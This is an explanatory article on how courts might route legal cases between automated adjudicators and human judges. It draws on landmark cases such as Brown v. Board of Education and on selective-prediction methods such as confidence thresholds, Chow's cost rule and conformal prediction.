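# Detecting novel legal cases and routing them from automated to human adjudicators

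## The routing decision and its basic terms

Courts and arbitration bodies handle many disputes that closely resemble one another, such as those over unpaid invoices, withheld deposits and parking fines. An automated adjudicator is a computer system whose output decides such a case unless a human takes the case over. Any court that used one would need a way to pick out the cases a human should decide. This choice is called the routing decision, and sending a case from the automated adjudicator to a human is called escalation.

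When a case file comes in, a routing rule scores it or checks it against conditions, and the case then goes to the machine or to a person. The rule may be a statute, a checklist or a second computer model. This procedure is simple, but deciding what the score should measure is hard, because a case can deserve a human judge for largely unrelated reasons.

### A deposit claim from filing to judgment

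Suppose a state lets an automated adjudicator handle small claims over rental deposits. A tenant moves out, and her landlord keeps her $1,400 deposit, saying the walls needed repainting. She files a claim online with the lease and photographs of the walls. He replies with a painter's invoice. State law allows deductions for damage but not for ordinary wear.

The automated adjudicator runs on a model, a statistical program fitted to past cases. The training data are the examples it learns from, say 40,000 closed deposit files. Each file has a label, "tenant won" or "tenant lost", which is the answer the model has to reproduce. In training, the model predicts the label, compares its prediction with the true label, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Language models learn in a similar way. They predict the next fragment of a text and adjust the strengths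 of their connections when the prediction is wrong (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 574*, 2026).

For the new claim, the model returns "tenant wins" with a confidence of 0.94. Confidence is the model's numerical estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, meaning that it matches the answer past cases point to. The routing rule in this state sends every claim with a confidence below 0.90 to a judge. This claim is above the threshold, so the system issues a judgment for $1,400 without a human reading the file, and the landlord pays. If the photographs had been too dark to show the walls, the confidence might have been 0.60, and the claim would have gone to a judge.

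### Three reasons to escalate

The 0.90 threshold guards against error, which here means deciding a case wrongly under current law. A case may also need a human because of unfamiliarity, meaning that it does not resemble the past cases the model learned from. Or it may need reconsideration, meaning that the model applies current law correctly but someone should re-examine the law itself.

A case can easily have one of these features without the others. The dark photographs create only a risk of error, because disputes over scuffed walls are common and nobody is challenging the rule about ordinary wear. If a tenant paid her deposit in gold coins, under a statute that covers deposits "in any form", the case would only be unfamiliar. The training files contain nothing like it, but the model may well give the right answer, and the statute needs no rethinking.

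Reconsideration alone is the awkward one. Suppose the state's supreme court held in 1962 that a tenant who leaves without giving a forwarding address forfeits the deposit. Our tenant gave none. The model returns "tenant loses" at 0.99, and it is correct: every trial court in the state would rule that way, and thousands of tenants have lost on the same facts. She argues that the rule made sense when a landlord could reach a former tenant only by post, and that her landlord had her phone number, her email address and the account from which she paid rent every month. She may or may not be right about that. But a routing rule that looks for low confidence or for strangeness will leave her case with the machine, and the 1962 rule will collect one more confirmation. (The best-known American case with ordinary-looking facts is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against school segregation.)

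Her surface facts are what happened between the parties as the file states it, without the legal theory or the remedy sought. They do not reveal the challenge. Only her argument does, if she makes one, and court papers do not reliably flag such arguments. In California, a person who signs a civil filing certifies that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on "a nonfrivolous argument for the extension, modification, or reversal of existing law" (Code of Civil Procedure, section 128.7, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 574*, 2026). The section requires the signer to identify factual claims that still lack evidence, but not legal claims that depend on a change in the law, so a program could not tell from the signature whether a filing contains such a legal claim.

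### Precedent, and who may change it

In common-law systems such as those of the United States and England, a court's decision on a point of law becomes a precedent, which lower courts in the same hierarchy must follow when the same point comes up. The court that made the decision normally follows it too, but can depart from it.

A judge who dislikes the result a precedent would require may be able to distinguish it. To do so, the judge finds a difference in the facts that matters to the reason for the rule, and holds that the rule does not apply to the new case. If the tenant had told the landlord in person which town she was moving to, a judge might say that the 1962 decision concerned landlords who had no idea where the tenant had gone. The 1962 decision would remain law but apply to slightly fewer cases. When a court overrules a precedent, it declares that the earlier decision is no longer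 law, and only the court that made the precedent or a court above it can do that. Doctrinal change, a change in the legal rule itself, can happen through overruling, a new distinction or a new doctrine.

In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson/American Express* (1989), the US Supreme Court said that a court of appeals must follow a Supreme Court precedent that directly controls a case, even if later decisions have undercut the precedent's reasoning. The court of appeals must leave the overruling to the Supreme Court.

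If a small-claims judge has to apply the 1962 rule, the tenant loses whether a judge or a machine decides the case, and the machine costs less. That is a decent argument for automation, but a judge can also look for grounds to distinguish the case, record the facts on which the challenge depends, and write reasons for a higher court to review. That review requires an appeal, and in California a small-claims plaintiff who loses on her own claim has no right to one. A routing scheme designed to allow reconsideration of the rule would therefore have to send some cases to a higher court, as well as routing cases to human adjudicators.

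### Why route cases at all

The usual motive for routing is to reduce judges' workload. Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 residents and had 2.26 million cases pending at the end of 2024, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, a report on a randomized trial with 1,559 trial judges. The researchers gave some of the judges a research and drafting assistant built on the language model GPT-4 and trained them to use it. Districts with a moderate share of trained judges resolved about 6.3 percent more cases a year, and the appeal rate fell slightly. This gain was useful but small relative to the backlog, and judges still decided every case. Routing is attractive because routine cases would take up none of a judge's time.

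Three American law professors set out the main positions in 2019. Tim Wu, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Eat the Law?*, expects AI to become part of existing systems of adjudication without replacing them. His case study is the control of hate speech on large online platforms, where software handles most of the material and people decide the harder questions. He sees some hope in such hybrids if they are designed well.

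Eugene Volokh is more favorable to AI judges. In *Chief Justice Robots*, he argues that an AI should be acceptable as a judge if its written opinions persuade expert evaluators as well as those of human judges do, however it works internally. He first considers AI as a kind of law clerk, then answers theoretical and practical objections to letting it decide cases.

In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), Rebecca Crootof argues that hybrid human-AI adjudication is likely to make the law stagnate and reduce judicial legitimacy, because turning rules into algorithms makes them more permanent and the common law already tends to preserve existing rules. She opens with a press report that an Estonian team was designing software to adjudicate claims of €7,000 or less, with an appeal to a human judge. In that design, the losing party routes the case to a human by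 appealing after the software has decided it.

Crootof's worry matters most for the tenant with no forwarding address. Wu's hybrid works only as well as it sorts cases, and a court that never hears the challenge to the 1962 rule has no chance to correct it. Volokh's test would detect a machine that writes bad opinions, but the opinion against this tenant could be accurate and well reasoned under the rule. Volokh could answer that a sufficiently persuasive machine would also write the opinion that abandons the rule. Perhaps it would, but someone would first have to give it the authority to overrule precedent, a far broader power than deciding small claims.

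### What exists at the end of 2026

In the American systems that come closest to automated adjudication, a human still signs the decision. The most advanced is the "AI Arbitrator" of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that administers arbitrations, in which the parties agree to accept a private arbitrator's decision instead of a court's. The AAA opened the system to users in November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

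The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the steps. The parties upload position statements, evidence and legal authority. The software summarises them, and the parties check and correct the summaries. The software then lists the key issues and analyses each one for a human arbitrator, who edits the issues and comments on the analysis. After that, it drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises as needed and issues. The parties never see the issue analysis or the draft award. The association insists that a human always decides the outcome. It reports that cases finish 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less.

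The AI Arbitrator is not an automated adjudicator, because its output decides nothing until a person adopts it. It is harder to say how much that person adds. *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, a lawyer's commentary on Mondaq written soon after the launch, reported that the association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review the file. The association's page now lists the points at which the arbitrator intervenes, but it doesn't give the share of drafts that arbitrators change, which would help show how much they contribute.

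The association applies the tool's routing rule at intake, admitting only construction disputes between two consenting parties who will argue on documents alone. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) notes that cases that depend on witness credibility are ineligible. Mondaq's *International Arbitration* adds that the claims must be of low value and free of complex factual or legal issues. Excluding witness testimony lowers the risk of error, and accepting only construction disputes makes unfamiliar cases less likely, because the software learned from more than 1,500 construction awards.

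The nearest safeguard for reconsideration is consent, because a party with a new legal argument can refuse an AI arbitrator and have an ordinary arbitration. This protects only a party who knows she has such an argument. Omer Er, a New York lawyer interviewed in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), sees a risk that learning from past awards will suppress novel arguments. This risk matters less in arbitration than in court, since an award binds its parties and sets no precedent.

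Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) says the association planned to extend the tool to other kinds of dispute during 2026, though Mayer Brown's November article still describes it as limited to construction.

Courts have gone less far. In February 2026, about half a dozen civil judges in Los Angeles County began testing Learned Hand, a program that summarises motions and drafts tentative rulings. Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must review and edit each draft before adopting it (*AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, 2026). The contract includes a roadmap for testing the tool in criminal, family and probate divisions (CalMatters, *California judges are testing a new AI clerk*, 2026). Every case in the pilot still goes to a judge, so the pilot involves no routing. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, told the Los Angeles Times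 he worries that a tentative ruling greatly influences the judge's position if it arrives before the judge has taken one.

### Legal limits on handing over the decision

California has enacted the first US state statute specifically on lawyers' and arbitrators' use of generative AI. The governor signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its central rule for arbitrators is that they may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. Attorneys may not delegate the practice of law to such tools, must take reasonable steps to verify their output, and must disclose their use in documents submitted to a court.

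The act regulates judges much more lightly. Legislators removed a requirement in an earlier version that judges disclose any reliance on generative AI in researching or drafting a ruling. The act only directs the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit Standard 10.80, under which judges should verify AI material and consider disclosing its use to create content for the public. The enacted text does not bar judges from delegating decisions to AI, although the R Street Institute, a think tank, has described the bill as doing so.

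It is unclear whether the AI Arbitrator can still operate in California. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) interpreted an early version of the bill as barring the tool from California-based arbitrations, and the association opposed the bill in the Assembly. The final text drops some earlier prohibitions, including one on delegating any task that could influence a decision, but still bans delegating "any part" of the process. It does not define delegation, and WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) lists the line between permissible assistance and impermissible delegation as unresolved. Letting software write the first analysis of every issue and then editing it could plausibly count as either.

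Courts elsewhere have begun to decide case by case what adjudicators may delegate to AI. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, Mayer Brown reports, the Quebec Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated decision-making authority to AI. The California ban is blunter than a routing rule would be, because it treats a deposit claim that the model would get right 99 times in 100 the same as a challenge to a sixty-year-old precedent.

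## Landmark cases whose facts looked ordinary

A landmark case is a decision that lawyers later recognise as having changed the law. Several famous ones, including *Brown v. Board of Education*, began with files that a routing rule based on surface facts would probably have left with an automated adjudicator. Although nobody proposes to automate constitutional suits, the *Brown* file from Topeka, Kansas, survives almost whole, so we can look for the point at which a detector could have flagged the case as novel.

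### The Topeka file

*Brown v. Board of Education Transcript of Record* (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 1951) contains the amended complaint that thirteen Black parents filed in federal court on 22 March 1951 for themselves and twenty children. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, backed the suit. A Kansas statute allowed larger cities to run separate elementary schools for white and Black children, and Topeka did so. The parents alleged that white schools had turned their children away because of race, and that the children had to travel up to two miles to Black schools that offered them less. They asked the court to declare the statute invalid under the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny anyone the equal protection of the laws.

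The school board objected that the complaint's paragraph on inferior opportunities was too vague to answer, and the judges told the plaintiffs to rewrite it. On 29 May the plaintiffs added the complaint's most important sentence, alleging that segregation "in and of itself" made the education inferior, apart from all other factors. The March version already attacked the statute, but a quick reader could have taken the grievance to be worse schools and longer journeys. A router that read the file only once, at filing, would have read it nearly ten weeks before that sentence was added.

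Three days before the trial, Judge Walter Huxman asked the plaintiffs' lawyer, Robert Carter, whether his general argument was that segregation itself violated the children's rights, even if everything else was equal. Carter said it was. Three judges then heard the case, as a statute required for suits to block a state law on constitutional grounds.

The evidence about the buildings was mixed. In *Brown v Board of Education of Topeka Statement as to Jurisdiction*, the parents' lawyers, Bledsoe, Scott and colleagues (1951), reported that 45 percent of white children attended schools newer than the newest Black school, but conceded that teachers' qualifications, class sizes and courses differed little. The judges found the eighteen white and four Black schools comparable. But they also found that segregation harmed Black children, because people usually understood it as a mark of inferiority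 and "a sense of inferiority affects the motivation of a child to learn".

The district court ruled for the school board in *Brown v. Board of Education of Topeka*. Huxman (1951) explained that two Supreme Court precedents controlled the case. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), a test case arranged by opponents of segregation, the Court upheld a Louisiana law requiring separate railway coaches and mentioned separate schools as an accepted practice. In *Gong Lum v. Rice* (1927), it let Mississippi send a child of Chinese descent to a school for "colored" children. Lawyers called the resulting rule "separate but equal".

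Two Supreme Court decisions from 1950 supported the opposite result. One ordered the University of Texas law school to admit a Black applicant, and the other stopped the University of Oklahoma from seating a Black graduate student apart from his classmates. Huxman admitted that it was "difficult to see why" the same reasoning would not cover younger children. But the Supreme Court had expressly left *Plessy* in place, and a lower court could not overrule it.

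A model that predicted a win for the board in August 1951 would have been right, as it was about the tenant who left no forwarding address. The human judges also ruled for the board, but they added the finding of harm that the Supreme Court later used.

The Supreme Court considered the Kansas case together with cases from South Carolina, Virginia and Delaware. Warren (1954) wrote in *Brown v. Board of Education of Topeka* that the cases rested on "different facts and different local conditions" but raised a common legal question. The Court held unanimously that segregated public schools deny equal protection even when their buildings and other tangible features are equal. It quoted the Kansas court's finding of harm and rejected any language in *Plessy* contrary to it. The same day, in *Bolling v. Sharpe*, the Court reached the same result for Washington, D.C., under the Fifth Amendment,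 because the Fourteenth binds only the states.

*Briggs v. Elliott*, the South Carolina case, would have posed a different problem for a router. School officials admitted that the Black schools were worse, so two of the three trial judges could give the usual remedy, an order to equalise the schools, and leave segregation in place. The third, Judge Waring, protested that the court was treating the suit as just another "separate but equal" case (the opinions appear in the National Park Service's *Court Decisions*). A router could easily make the same mistake, because both the wrong and the remedy were familiar. In Topeka, the schools were nearly equal, which largely ruled out that remedy and left the parties to argue about the "separate but equal" rule itself.

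### Which parts of the file were new

The same board had defended nearly the same case 48 years earlier. *William Reynolds vs. The Board of Education of the City of Topeka* (1902), a Kansas Supreme Court petition in the state archives, concerned eight-year-old Raoul Reynolds, whose integrated school had burned down. The board built a modern brick school for white children and sent Black children to an older building. Raoul's father invoked the Fourteenth Amendment and also complained that the buildings were unequal.

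He lost on both points. In *Reynolds v. Board of Education*, Burch (1903) quoted the same passage from *Plessy* that Huxman would quote in 1951. Burch upheld an 1879 statute whose clause on separate schools was still in the 1949 code, word for word. Other Topeka parents sued and lost in 1930. A father's win in 1941 was consistent with the old rule, because he won only on the ground that Black seventh-graders lacked the teaching and facilities of the junior high schools, as Rosenblum recounts in *The Segregation of Topeka's Public School System, 1879-1951*.

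Courts across the country had upheld school segregation laws. In *Briggs*, Judge Parker cited nineteen decisions supporting such laws and reported that a diligent search had found none striking one down under the Fourteenth Amendment. The Topeka case therefore looked very familiar on its surface facts.

Some parts of *Brown* were unfamiliar. Reynolds had wanted a place for one boy, while the parents in *Brown* sued for every Black child in a similar position in Kansas. They brought nine expert witnesses, some to testify about the effects of segregation on children, and relied on the two university decisions of 1950. These differences were in the remedy, the evidence and the legal argument, so a program that read only the surface facts would miss them.

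The argument in the 1951 complaint was also not new. Burch quoted an 1849 Massachusetts decision in which the plaintiff's side had argued that separate schools deepened "the odious distinction of caste", a claim the judges doubted. A detector looking for new arguments might therefore have missed the 1951 complaint as well, though it could have picked up the expert evidence.

Judges' expressions of doubt would not have been a reliable signal either. Huxman described the constitutional question as "not free from difficulty". Burch used the same words in 1903, but about whether the legislature had authorised Topeka's separate schools at all. He had no doubts about the Fourteenth Amendment. He even counted it in the statute's favor that nobody had taken a school segregation law to the US Supreme Court, which he saw as "remarkable consensus" among lawyers. An automated adjudicator that decided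 such cases cheaply and without appeals would make this kind of apparent consensus much more common.

### Four shorter files

*Donoghue v. Stevenson* is the landmark case that most resembles a small claim. In 1928 May Donoghue drank ginger beer in a café in Paisley, Scotland, and, by her account, the remains of a snail came out of the bottle. She fell ill and sued the manufacturer. An intake clerk would have seen a contaminated drink, an illness and a request for damages. The one complication was that a friend had bought the drink, so Donoghue had no contract with anyone. Without a contract, a manufacturer generally owed the consumer no duty of care. Scotland's Court of Session had recently applied that rule in *Mullen v. Barr* (1929), where the bottles allegedly contained mice, and it dismissed Donoghue's claim too. In 1932 the House of Lords reversed by three votes to two, holding that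 manufacturers must take reasonable care to avoid injuring consumers of their products. Much of the modern British law of negligence developed from that decision.

*Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) would have looked to the clerk like an ordinary case about a break-in at a Florida pool hall. Clarence Gideon could not afford a lawyer and asked the trial judge for one. The judge refused because Florida supplied lawyers only to defendants facing the death penalty. Gideon defended himself, lost, and received a five-year prison sentence. Under *Betts v. Brady* (1942), a state had to provide a lawyer only in special circumstances, such as a defendant's illiteracy, and Gideon claimed none. He believed the Constitution already entitled him to a lawyer and did not ask any court to overrule *Betts*. The Supreme Court told the parties to argue whether it should reconsider *Betts*, found the facts of the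 two cases nearly indistinguishable, and overruled *Betts*. States have since had to provide lawyers for felony defendants who cannot afford them.

The challenge was even less visible in *Erie Railroad v. Tompkins* (1938). Harry Tompkins was walking beside a railway line in Pennsylvania at night when something projecting from a passing train, apparently a door, struck him, and he lost an arm. Injury claims against railroads were common. The parties disagreed about whether Pennsylvania's courts would treat him as a trespasser, to whom the railroad owed very little, and whether a federal court had to follow them. Under *Swift v. Tyson* (1842), federal judges could often ignore a state's judge-made law and apply general principles of their own. The railroad argued only that *Swift* left room for the Pennsylvania rule, but the Supreme Court overruled *Swift*. Federal courts must now apply state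 law, including judge-made law, to most disputes that reach them only because the parties come from different states. The lawyers' filings did not request that change, so a program could not have detected the challenge by searching them for such a request.

*Chevron v. NRDC* (1984) is even harder to detect, because the justices seem not to have recognized its importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had let states treat all the equipment in a plant as one source of pollution. A company could then replace a machine without a strict permit review if the plant's total emissions did not rise significantly. An environmental group sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the agency. Justice Stevens wrote that a court should ask whether Congress had settled the precise question and, if it had not, accept the agency's reading of the statute if it was permissible.

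In *The Story of Chevron*, Merrill (2014) calls Chevron an "accidental landmark". Using Justice Blackmun's papers, he shows that the justices were at first closely divided over the bubble and that nobody paid much attention to Stevens's new wording about review. According to a Cato Institute review of Merrill's later book, the test takes up two paragraphs of a 27-page opinion, and it was the federal appeals court in Washington that recognised it as new. In Law & Liberty's *The Rise and Fall of Chevron*, a former intern who worked on the government's brief recalls that he had no idea the case would matter outside the Clean Air Act.

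*Chevron* became the most frequently cited administrative law opinion in history, according to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Nearly thirty years after the decision, *Making Law Out of Nothing at All* (Lawson and Kam, 2013) still listed basic disputes about its test, including which agency interpretations it covered. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024. No intake rule could have identified the case as a landmark, and it would be unfair to fault software for that, since experienced lawyers missed its importance even with the finished opinion in front of them.

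### Cases with visibly new facts

Other landmarks would have been easy to flag. In *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* (1980), a General Electric scientist sought a patent on a bacterium itself, which he had engineered to break down crude oil. The patent office refused because it considered living things unpatentable. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the patent statute covered a living thing made by a human. Earlier patent files mostly concerned machines and chemicals, so a model trained on them would have had few similar applications to compare with this one.

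*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) is a mixed example because the charges, armed robberies of phone shops, were ordinary but the evidence was novel. Without a warrant, investigators had obtained 127 days of records showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had used, almost 13,000 location points. Earlier decisions had denied constitutional protection to bank records and dialled phone numbers because customers hand that information to a company. The Court changed the law by distinguishing those decisions, refusing to extend them to long-term location tracking. A detector would have needed to analyse the dispute over the evidence as well as the account of the robberies, and to do so early enough, because location records now appear in routine prosecutions.

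New facts can also leave the law unchanged. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), animal rights campaigners sued on behalf of a macaque that had photographed itself with an unattended camera. A federal appeals court applied its existing rule that animals can sue only where a statute plainly allows it, which the copyright statute does not. A detector of unfamiliar cases would have sent this one to a human adjudicator, although there was little to reconsider.

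| | Law changed | Law unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary facts** | *Donoghue* (1932), *Erie* (1938), *Brown* (1954), *Gideon* (1963), *Chevron* (1984) | *Reynolds* (1903), *Mullen* (1929) |
| **New facts** | *Chakrabarty* (1980), *Carpenter* (2018) | *Naruto* (2018) |

The column a case belongs in depends on when the table is filled in. A lawyer filling it in during the summer of 1984 would probably have put *Chevron* in the right column, and *Brown* belonged there for almost three years after the Kansas judgment.

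### How far the examples reach

If a detector scores files only on their surface facts, two files with the same surface facts get the same score, so no threshold can send one to a human and leave the other with the machine. In the top row, *Reynolds* and *Brown* have nearly the same surface facts, as do *Mullen* and *Donoghue*, and the Supreme Court itself said much the same of *Betts* and *Gideon*. A detector could separate *Reynolds* from *Brown* by the date or by the university decisions of 1950, but it would then be using the state of the law as well as the facts.

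The table doesn't measure how often landmark cases have ordinary facts, because its cases were chosen for being famous and illustrating a point. Five of its seven landmarks had ordinary facts, but that doesn't mean a fact-based detector misses 71 percent of landmarks. If a country had produced 200 landmarks and 190 of them had strikingly new facts, an author could still fill the top left cell from the remaining ten. The stories that law teachers like to repeat may also be unrepresentative, since a snail in a bottle is easier to remember than a change in pension law.

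We also don't know how many ordinary files changed nothing. The University of Nebraska's Plains Humanities site lists at least eleven Kansas suits over school segregation between 1881 and 1949. Parents won some of them on narrower grounds. Burch describes two in which the court held that boards in smaller cities had no statutory power to segregate. None of the eleven ended "separate but equal". A rule that escalated every Kansas file of this type would therefore have sent at least twelve to a human to catch one landmark, *Brown*, and the histories may have missed other suits. The ratio is far worse for *Gideon*. Florida had to release or retry more than a thousand prisoners who had been convicted without a lawyer, and nearly all of their files had left the law unchanged.

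To measure the miss rate, researchers would need a list of cases that changed the law, chosen without regard to their facts, such as every overruling by one court over fifty years or the decisions that later judges cite most. They would then have to recover each file as it stood at intake and score its novelty against earlier cases. Scoring a sample of cases from the same years that left the law unchanged would give the false alarm rate.

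Even that study would count only the changes that courts made. William Reynolds raised the same constitutional objection against the same board as the parents in *Brown*, and if the rule was wrong in 1954, it was presumably no better in 1903. Yet training data built from a list of landmarks would label his case as one that needed no human.

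## Abstaining when the model is unsure

The deposit claim with the photographs went to the machine because the model's confidence, 0.94, was above the state's threshold of 0.90. Computer scientists call this selective prediction, where the model answers some cases and abstains on the rest. The idea dates from the 1950s, and researchers have recently tried it on cases from the European Court of Human Rights.

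### How a threshold sorts a docket

A selective predictor consists of a classifier, which returns an answer such as "tenant wins", and a confidence function, which returns a score that the system compares with a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

Suppose the state tests its model on 1,000 closed claims it kept out of the training data, and the model gets 900 right. The results at four thresholds might look like this. The last column is based on the assumptions that a judge's review costs $60, a wrong judgment costs $600, and judges make no mistakes.

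| Threshold | Claims the model decides | Wrong | Coverage | Selective risk | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 10.0% | $60,000 |
| 0.80 | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5.0% | $36,000 |
| 0.90 | 600 | 15 | 60% | 2.5% | $33,000 |
| 0.98 | 250 | 2 | 25% | 0.8% | $46,200 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, and a smaller area is better.

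An ideal confidence score would rank all 900 right answers above all 100 wrong ones, so the state could automate 90 percent of its docket without error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap between real scores and this ideal to five sources: inherently ambiguous cases, models too simple for the task, bad ranking, small test samples, and practical defects such as a change in the data after training.

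They also found that recalibration, the usual fix for overconfident models, does little to improve the ranking of cases. Recalibration rescales the scores so that answers scored 0.90 are right nine times in ten. But if the same formula adjusts every score, the cases stay in almost the same order and the risk-coverage curve barely changes. Recalibration therefore helps a court set the threshold, but doesn't help it identify which of two confident answers is wrong.

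A system that abstains usually withholds its answer from the judge. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), an analysis of credit decisions and reoffending predictions under UK law, argues that showing the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain is more likely to support meaningful human judgment. The paper leaves open whether the decisions would be better. The Los Angeles district attorney's worry about tentative rulings would also apply to predictions shown this way.

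### Chow's cost rule

The threshold of 0.90 gives the lowest total cost in the table, and a short derivation shows why. Chow (1957), who was designing machines to read printed characters, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Most people use the version Highleyman (1962) set out, which has one cost for an error and a smaller one for a rejection.

Let E be the cost of a wrong judgment, R the cost of a human review, and p the chance that the model's answer is wrong. Automating the case costs p × E on average, and sending it to a judge costs R. The machine should therefore decide the case when p × E is no greater than R, or:

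p ≤ R / E

If a review costs $60 and an error costs $600, the ratio is 0.10, so the machine should decide any case in which its confidence is at least 0.90. If an error cost $3,000, perhaps because the tenant then couldn't pay the deposit on her next flat, the ratio would be 0.02 and the threshold 0.98, and judges would review 750 of the 1,000 claims. A review that costs more than half as much as an error is never worthwhile, because the more likely of two answers has at most a 50 percent chance of being wrong.

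The rule only requires knowing whether the probability is above the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when the ratio is 0.2, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, since both are above 0.80. Errors in the estimated probability matter near the threshold, where they can change the decision. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each answer. A state might want separate thresholds anyway if it thinks that wrongly denying a tenant $1,400 does more harm than wrongly charging a landlord who owns forty flats.

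Many judges would refuse to assign a numerical penalty to a wrong judgment. They could instead set a maximum selective risk and automate as many cases as possible without exceeding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) compares this approach with Chow's. With a limit of 2.5 percent, the table again gives a threshold of 0.90. Someone must still make the difficult choice to accept fifteen wrong judgments in 600.

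### Where the confidence number comes from

Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) describe *The Craft of Selective Prediction* as the first systematic study of selective prediction on legal cases. It compares four ways of computing confidence. The simplest is top class probability, which is the largest of the probabilities a classifier assigns to the possible answers in its last step. This requires no extra computation, but neural networks often give high probabilities to wrong answers.

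The other three use Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's internal units, usually during training, so that the network doesn't depend too much on any one unit. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and runs the same file through the network several times, with different units off each time. Large swings in the answer suggest that the model has little basis for it.

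Take two deposit claims and ten runs for each. In the first claim, every run gives "tenant wins" a probability of 0.60. In the second, five runs give 0.99 and five give 0.21, which also averages 0.60. The three dropout measures treat these claims differently:

- Sampled maximum probability averages the runs and takes the largest average, so both claims score 0.60.
- Probability variance measures how widely the runs spread around their average, and a smaller spread counts as higher confidence. The first claim has no spread at all, so this measure rates it as safe, although the model gives the tenant a 40 percent chance of losing.
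- BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, takes the uncertainty of the averaged answer and subtracts the average uncertainty of the individual runs. For the first claim nothing remains. For the second, more than half of the uncertainty remains, because it comes from the runs contradicting one another.

The first claim looks like a close case on the evidence, while the second looks more like a kind of case the model never properly learned. Either might need a judge, so a court would probably not want to rely on variance alone.

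### Eighty configurations, three tasks

Santosh and colleagues used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. They trained the models on 9,000 cases from 2001 to 2016 and ran the final test on 1,000 cases from 2017 to 2019. In the first task, the model used the court's statement of the facts to identify which of 14 Convention articles the applicant said the state had violated. In the second, it used the same statement to identify which articles the court found violated. The third task was the same as the second, except that the model was also given the list of alleged articles.

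The researchers combined five language models with four training methods and the four confidence measures, for a total of 80 configurations per task. The models are from the BERT family, which preceded current chatbots, and are small by today's standards.

On average, all three dropout measures beat top class probability on every task. With ordinary training on the violation-finding task, replacing top class probability with BALD reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve from 19.8 to 13.8 for the general-purpose BERT model and from 22.8 to 10.3 for LexLM-large, the biggest legal model. The dropout measures took more computation, because the study ran each file through the network ten times instead of once.

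LexLM-large was also the most accurate model overall. It had the best confidence scores on the easiest task, identifying the alleged articles, but was overconfident on both tasks that involved actual violations. A court that bought the most accurate model might therefore get one whose confidence scores are a less reliable guide to when it should abstain.

InCaseLawBERT, which was trained on Indian and American cases but none from the European court, was less accurate than the other legal models. Yet among the legal models of ordinary size, its confidence scores were the best at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The researchers suspect that the models trained on the European court's texts had picked up accidental patterns that made them overconfident. This possibility deserves a follow-up because a court would want to train a model on its own archive.

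Penalising confident mistakes during training improved the model's average confidence scores without hurting accuracy, but training it to give an explicit "abstain" answer made those scores worse. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) reports a similar result for newer language models, with most of the apparent benefit of abstention training coming from better answers and little from better decisions about when to answer.

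The study compares whole curves, so it does not report how many cases a court could automate at, say, 5 percent risk. It also states that it does not endorse using such models in courts.

### A guarantee from past cases

A threshold of 0.90 is of little use if the model's probabilities are wrong. Conformal prediction avoids this problem by setting the threshold from the model's record on past cases. It returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a rate the court chooses. The usual version, split conformal prediction, would work like this for deposits.

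The state sets aside 99 closed claims that the model has not trained on, called the calibration cases. For each one, it computes a strangeness score, which is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. If the model gave "tenant wins" 0.94 and she won, the score is 0.06. If she lost, it is 0.94. The state then sorts the 99 scores and, for a target of 90 percent, takes the 90th from the bottom. (In general, it multiplies the target by one more than the number of calibration cases and rounds up.)

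If the 90th score is 0.70, the program keeps every answer to a new claim whose strangeness score would be 0.70 or less, meaning every answer with a probability of at least 0.30. When the model gives "tenant wins" a probability of 0.94, the program keeps only that answer and decides the claim itself. When the probability is 0.60, it keeps both answers and sends the claim to a judge. With only two possible answers and one cut-off, this is the same as an ordinary confidence threshold of 0.70, except that the threshold comes from the calibration cases.

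The guarantee assumes that the new claim and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which the hundred claims could have arrived is equally likely. The new claim's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It has a 90 percent chance of ranking among the lowest 90, and whenever it does, the set contains the right answer. This holds even if the model is bad, but a bad model returns more sets that contain both answers.

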